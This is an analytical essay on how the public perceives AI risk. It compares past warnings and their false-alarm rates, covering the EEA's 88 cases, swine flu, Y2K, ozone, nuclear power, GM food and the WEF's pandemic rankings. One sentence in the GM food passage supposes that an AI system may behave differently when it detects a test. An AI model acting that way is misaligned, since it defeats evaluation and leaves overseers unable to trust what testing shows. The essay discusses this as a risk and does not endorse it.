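*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the argument that talk of extinction serves the industry and distracts from present harm. That argument holds only if such talk increased investment and the investment then drew attention away from people already suffering harm. A simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT attracted it and also led more people to worry about the future. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harm, but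 it questions whether they owe their prominence to talk of extinction.

Campaigners have reason to choose the message that gains most support, and extinction does not seem to be it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children's welfare moved people most towards action, and those about existential risk moved them least. The researchers work on campaigns, so they had a practical interest in getting the answer right. The result suggests that activists who keep talking about extinction either don't realise the message is weak or use it because they believe it.

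People can also profit from calming fear. The technology investor Marc Andreessen calls availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. In *Availability Cascades*, he introduces the idea with a line from the journalist H. L. Mencken about politicians who alarm the public with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation. Kuran and Sunstein's theory applies equally to an industry that encourages people to ignore a real danger.

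Politicians have been slower to use fear of AI than Mencken's remark would suggest. Battiston and colleagues found that AI featured little in party platforms and parties' social media posts. In their experiment, the pessimistic and optimistic statements each had more effect on people who had started out with the opposite view of technology, so the messages brought opinions closer together. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about three points less willing to sign a petition. These results may help explain why parties say little about AI, since neither effect would help a party much if it wanted an issue that divides voters and energises its supporters.

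A speaker's motive can change how much a claim should persuade us, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose we think a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and a company that profits from alarm would warn us 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. The company's warning should raise our estimate only to about 14 per cent. The same warning should raise it to 50 per cent if it came from an observer with nothing to gain who would warn us 90 per cent of the time about a real danger but only 10 per cent of the time about a false one. Neither warning is a reason to lower our estimate below 10 per cent. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from someone who profits from calm.

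### Whether experts are right and the public biased

Much of this research began with the question of why people fear things that experts consider minor risks. Critics object that this assumes the experts are right. Kasperson and colleagues reject that assumption, writing that there is no "true" risk that society then distorts. They point out that technical assessments of Three Mile Island missed most of the cost because they counted only injuries, deaths and damage. Slovic thought that laypeople often lacked information but had a fuller idea of risk than experts because they also considered fairness, consent and the interests of future generations.

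Research published by Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE, 2001) found that people combine news with personal experience and local knowledge rather than passively absorbing what experts or newspapers tell them. It also concluded that the theory of social amplification raised useful questions but did not fully explain the media's influence.

For AI, it isn't clear which experts would set the standard, since their estimates of catastrophe differ widely. Experts are also sometimes the more worried group, as the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of a serious AI accident or attack showed. An AI researcher may know how likely a system is to replace clerical workers but has no special authority on how much unemployment would be acceptable.

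However, it makes little sense to say that society has amplified a judgement of risk if no such judgement can be wrong. Some beliefs can be checked. In the control group of Battiston and colleagues' experiment, only 24 per cent knew that language models work by prediction. About 12 per cent came close when estimating the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high. These errors are mistakes whatever a person's values are, but they don't show that the 66 per cent who expected AI to reduce employment were wrong, because someone can misunderstand how a machine works and still be right about what an employer will do with it.

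## How earlier warnings and risk rankings turned out

Many technologies and diseases have caused concern before anyone recorded much harm from them. If most of those fears had proved mistaken, that would be a reason to doubt the present concern about AI. In studies that counted past warnings, the share of false alarms ranged from about 5 to 42 per cent, mainly because researchers disagree about what a false alarm is.

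### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2013 the European Environment Agency (EEA), a European Union body, published the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies mostly about hazards that governments had ignored for too long. In one chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite mistake by checking each of 88 cases that critics had called overreactions against the scientific evidence.

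Only four cases met the definition of a false alarm, which required that a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and that later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent), that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
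| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Four false alarms out of 88 warnings is less than 5 per cent, but the other 84 warnings weren't all correct. Counting only the real risks and the false alarms raises the share to four in 32, or 12.5 per cent. The rule about regulation also leaves out some relevant fears. Many British parents refused the MMR vaccine because they believed it caused autism. Large studies found no link, but the case doesn't count as a false alarm because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms to the false ones would raise the share to 15 in 43, or 35 per cent.

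A "real" risk could also be much smaller than people had feared. Acid rain counted as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although most forests showed no known harm. By that standard, AI would probably already count as a real risk based on fraud alone, even if the warnings about extinction were wrong.

Cox (2007) objected to these criteria in *Regulatory False Positives* when Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the count. He argued that they had classed risks as real without proof of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. If half of the 28 risks classed as real were unproven, the four false alarms would make up 22 per cent of the 18 cases still settled.

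Most of the 88 cases came from four works rather than a random sample. Several of these works were by critics of regulation, who had good reason to pick the clearest overreactions. That makes it more impressive that so few passed the test. But critics may have overlooked false alarms that regulators quickly corrected, and they had no reason to list true warnings that everyone accepted. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, warn that choosing convenient or prominent cases can lead to error. They compiled a list of 2,878 risks and drew 100 at random. They used this sample to compare how strict the rules were, not to find out which fears were justified, but a similar sample could give a fairer rate of false alarms.

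Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers, but their count can't establish this because they had no comparable sample of ignored dangers. The EEA's first volume contained only cases of ignored dangers, but its editors had selected them.

### A higher rate among public controversies

The sociologist Allan Mazur assessed warnings from 31 public controversies of 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had listed. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent. Even if these had been a random sample, there are too few cases to place the true rate more precisely than between about 25 and 60 per cent.

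Mazur found that warnings were more often true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from officials or campaigners. They were also more often true when other health scares were not already in the news. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others.

Judged by this pattern, the huge audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is no evidence for or against his warning. Two other facts would count against it, because his post was not a research report and it appeared when AI was already in the news. But similar facts would have counted against Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, which Hansen and Tickner class as a real risk. She wrote *Silent Spring* as a journalist, soon after other chemical scares.

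### A false alarm that may have been worth acting on

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu strain resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Until then, every new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate all Americans, but the epidemic never came. The government stopped after about 40 million vaccinations because of reports that the vaccine might cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December it had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

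By Hansen and Tickner's figures, the vaccination programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, a 6 per cent chance of a pandemic would have been enough to justify the spending, leaving aside the lives at stake either way. Acting on the alarm could therefore have been reasonable even though it turned out to be false.

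Even when a small chance of disaster justifies doing something, it doesn't justify every expensive response, and officials might have found a cheaper precaution. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. A British experiment had also infected six volunteers with the virus, and four of them developed only minor symptoms.

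### Four technologies and what prevention contributed

| Case | Warning | What followed | What prevention contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | Computers would misread "00" as 1900 and fail | Mostly minor faults | Repairs removed real errors, but how much damage they averted is uncertain |
| Ozone depletion | Industrial gases would destroy the layer that blocks ultraviolet light | Severe thinning, especially over Antarctica | A global phase-out of the gases averted far greater damage |
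| Nuclear power | Accidents would release radiation | Few major accidents, including Chernobyl and Fukushima | Safety rules probably helped, but nobody can count the accidents they prevented |
| Genetically modified (GM) food | New genes would make food harmful | No established harm to consumers from approved products | Tests stopped at least one allergenic crop before sale |

Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by most estimates, on repairs for the year 2000 problem. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. As with AI, one flaw could exist in thousands of systems at once. Unlike people working on AI, engineers knew what the fault was and when it would cause failures, and could test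 a repair by setting a computer's clock forward.

**Ozone depletion.** Ozone depletion is the best example of a well-founded warning that led to successful prevention. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 onwards avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Scientists could make this estimate because they understood the chemistry and could measure the ozone layer. As with ozone depletion, the worst harm expected from AI lies in the future, and many countries may have to act together. But researchers cannot measure how close AI is to causing a catastrophe, and far more of the economy depends on AI than ever depended on ozone-depleting gases.

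Nuclear power, like AI, carried a small chance of a terrible accident, and expert estimates of that chance differed widely. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1975 American study that put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, which happened four years later, between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. For a country with 100 reactors, that range runs from one accident every two and a half years to one every 250 years.

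Concern about nuclear power may have caused harm. Critics argue that it stopped the construction of American plants and left the country more dependent on fossil fuels, which also kill people. But American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, largely because borrowing was expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. Public fear probably deserves only part of the blame. If AI development slowed, it would be just as easy to blame public concern alone and overlook costs or weak demand.

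Concern about **GM food** has persisted through three decades of use without established harm to consumers' health. In 2013, Hansen and Tickner still classed GM organisms as undecided. Another passage of the EEA's report, quoted by The Nature Institute, warned that weak safety standards could make GM crops a future "late lessons" case. In the 1990s, a company abandoned a soybean with a Brazil nut gene after testing showed that it could trigger nut allergies. AI has also spread widely while many people remain uneasy about it, but AI already has documented victims, and unlike a soybean, an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test.

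### The World Economic Forum's record on pandemics

Risk rankings can also serve as warnings, and COVID-19 provides a test of the best-known one. These are the positions that the World Economic Forum's panel gave to infectious disease:

| Edition | Recent outbreak | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 and 2008 | SARS and bird flu | Top five by impact |
| 2015 | Ebola in West Africa | 2nd by impact |
| 2020 | None as prominent | 10th by impact, outside the top ten by likelihood |
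| 2021 | COVID-19 | 1st by impact, 4th by likelihood |
| 2025 and 2026 | COVID-19, several years earlier | 27th for severity over two years |

The World Economic Forum published *The Global Risks Report 2020* eight days before China locked down Wuhan, as Knutson (2020) points out in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*. Its panel had chosen five environmental dangers as the most likely risks of the next ten years. The Forum's specialists were more concerned about disease than the panel was. A year earlier, the Forum had warned that the world was not ready for a significant pandemic (World Economic Forum, 2019). In the 2020 report's health chapter, titled "False Positive", it said that no country was fully prepared (World Economic Forum, 2020).

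A panel could reasonably have ranked a pandemic tenth and then been unlucky. Four severe respiratory pandemics began between 1918 and 2020, leaving out the milder one of 2009. That is about one every 27 years, counting from 1918 to 2026. At that rate, the chance of one is about 7 per cent in any two years and 31 per cent in any ten.

The changes in rank are harder to defend. After the Ebola outbreak, infectious disease ranked second by impact. Five years later it ranked tenth, although nothing suggests that a severe pandemic had become much less likely. It ranked first once COVID-19 arrived, according to Heires (2021), in *World Economic Forum*. *Contagious diseases, climate change 'key global risks'* reports that about 58 per cent of respondents to the same survey called it a critical danger for the next two years. That was accurate, but it was hardly a forecast, because the pandemic had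 already begun.

The Forum has changed its questions since then, so the fall from first place to 27th exaggerates the change in opinion. The United Nations repeated its survey questions, which makes its results easier to compare. Between 2024 and 2026, biological risks and new pandemics fell more in importance to respondents than any other risk. Xinhua reports that biological risks fell eight places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each danger.

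Better vaccines could justify some of this decline, but fading memory is more likely to be the main cause. StrategicRisk's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* reports that Børge Brende, president of the World Economic Forum, wrote after the 2020 lockdowns began that people feel most threatened by "what feels closest". In the Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026), an Imperial College London executive argues that the threat from deliberately released pathogens is growing, which would justify more concern.

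The Forum's panels have also had successes. They placed a collapse in asset prices among the top five risks by impact in 2007 and 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis. According to the chart of past results in the World Economic Forum's 2020 report, financial risks then led the impact ranking every year until 2014, when the main crash was over. Panels may sometimes spot a danger early, but they tend to keep ranking it highly after it has struck.

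This record makes AI's rank weaker evidence of either danger or safety. Its recent rise could reflect two years of prominent news about AI, and its rank could fall again without AI becoming safer. Its 30th place in the two-year ranking offers little reassurance, since the panel left infectious disease out of its ten most likely risks just before the worst pandemic in a century.

### Why no past rate applies directly to AI

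The base rate for AI, meaning the share of comparable past warnings that were false, depends on which warnings count as comparable. The share is 42 per cent for mid-century health scares and between 5 and 22 per cent for Hansen and Tickner's regulated cases. Neither group closely resembles AI. Saccharin, another of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms, remained the same chemical while scientists spent years finding out why it caused cancer in rats but apparently not in people. AI systems can change greatly between the start of a study and its publication, and they may eventually speed up their own development.

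Some of the strongest warnings about AI come from people who build it, whereas Hansen and Tickner describe industries that recruited scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of their products. None of the four technologies compared combines these features.

Warnings about AI also cover several separate risks, and a single rate can't apply to all of them. Criminals already use AI for fraud, its effect on employment is uncertain, and human extinction would be unlike anything in the historical lists. Even a much longer list would be a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because anyone alive to compile it would find that every past prediction of extinction had failed, however great the danger had been.
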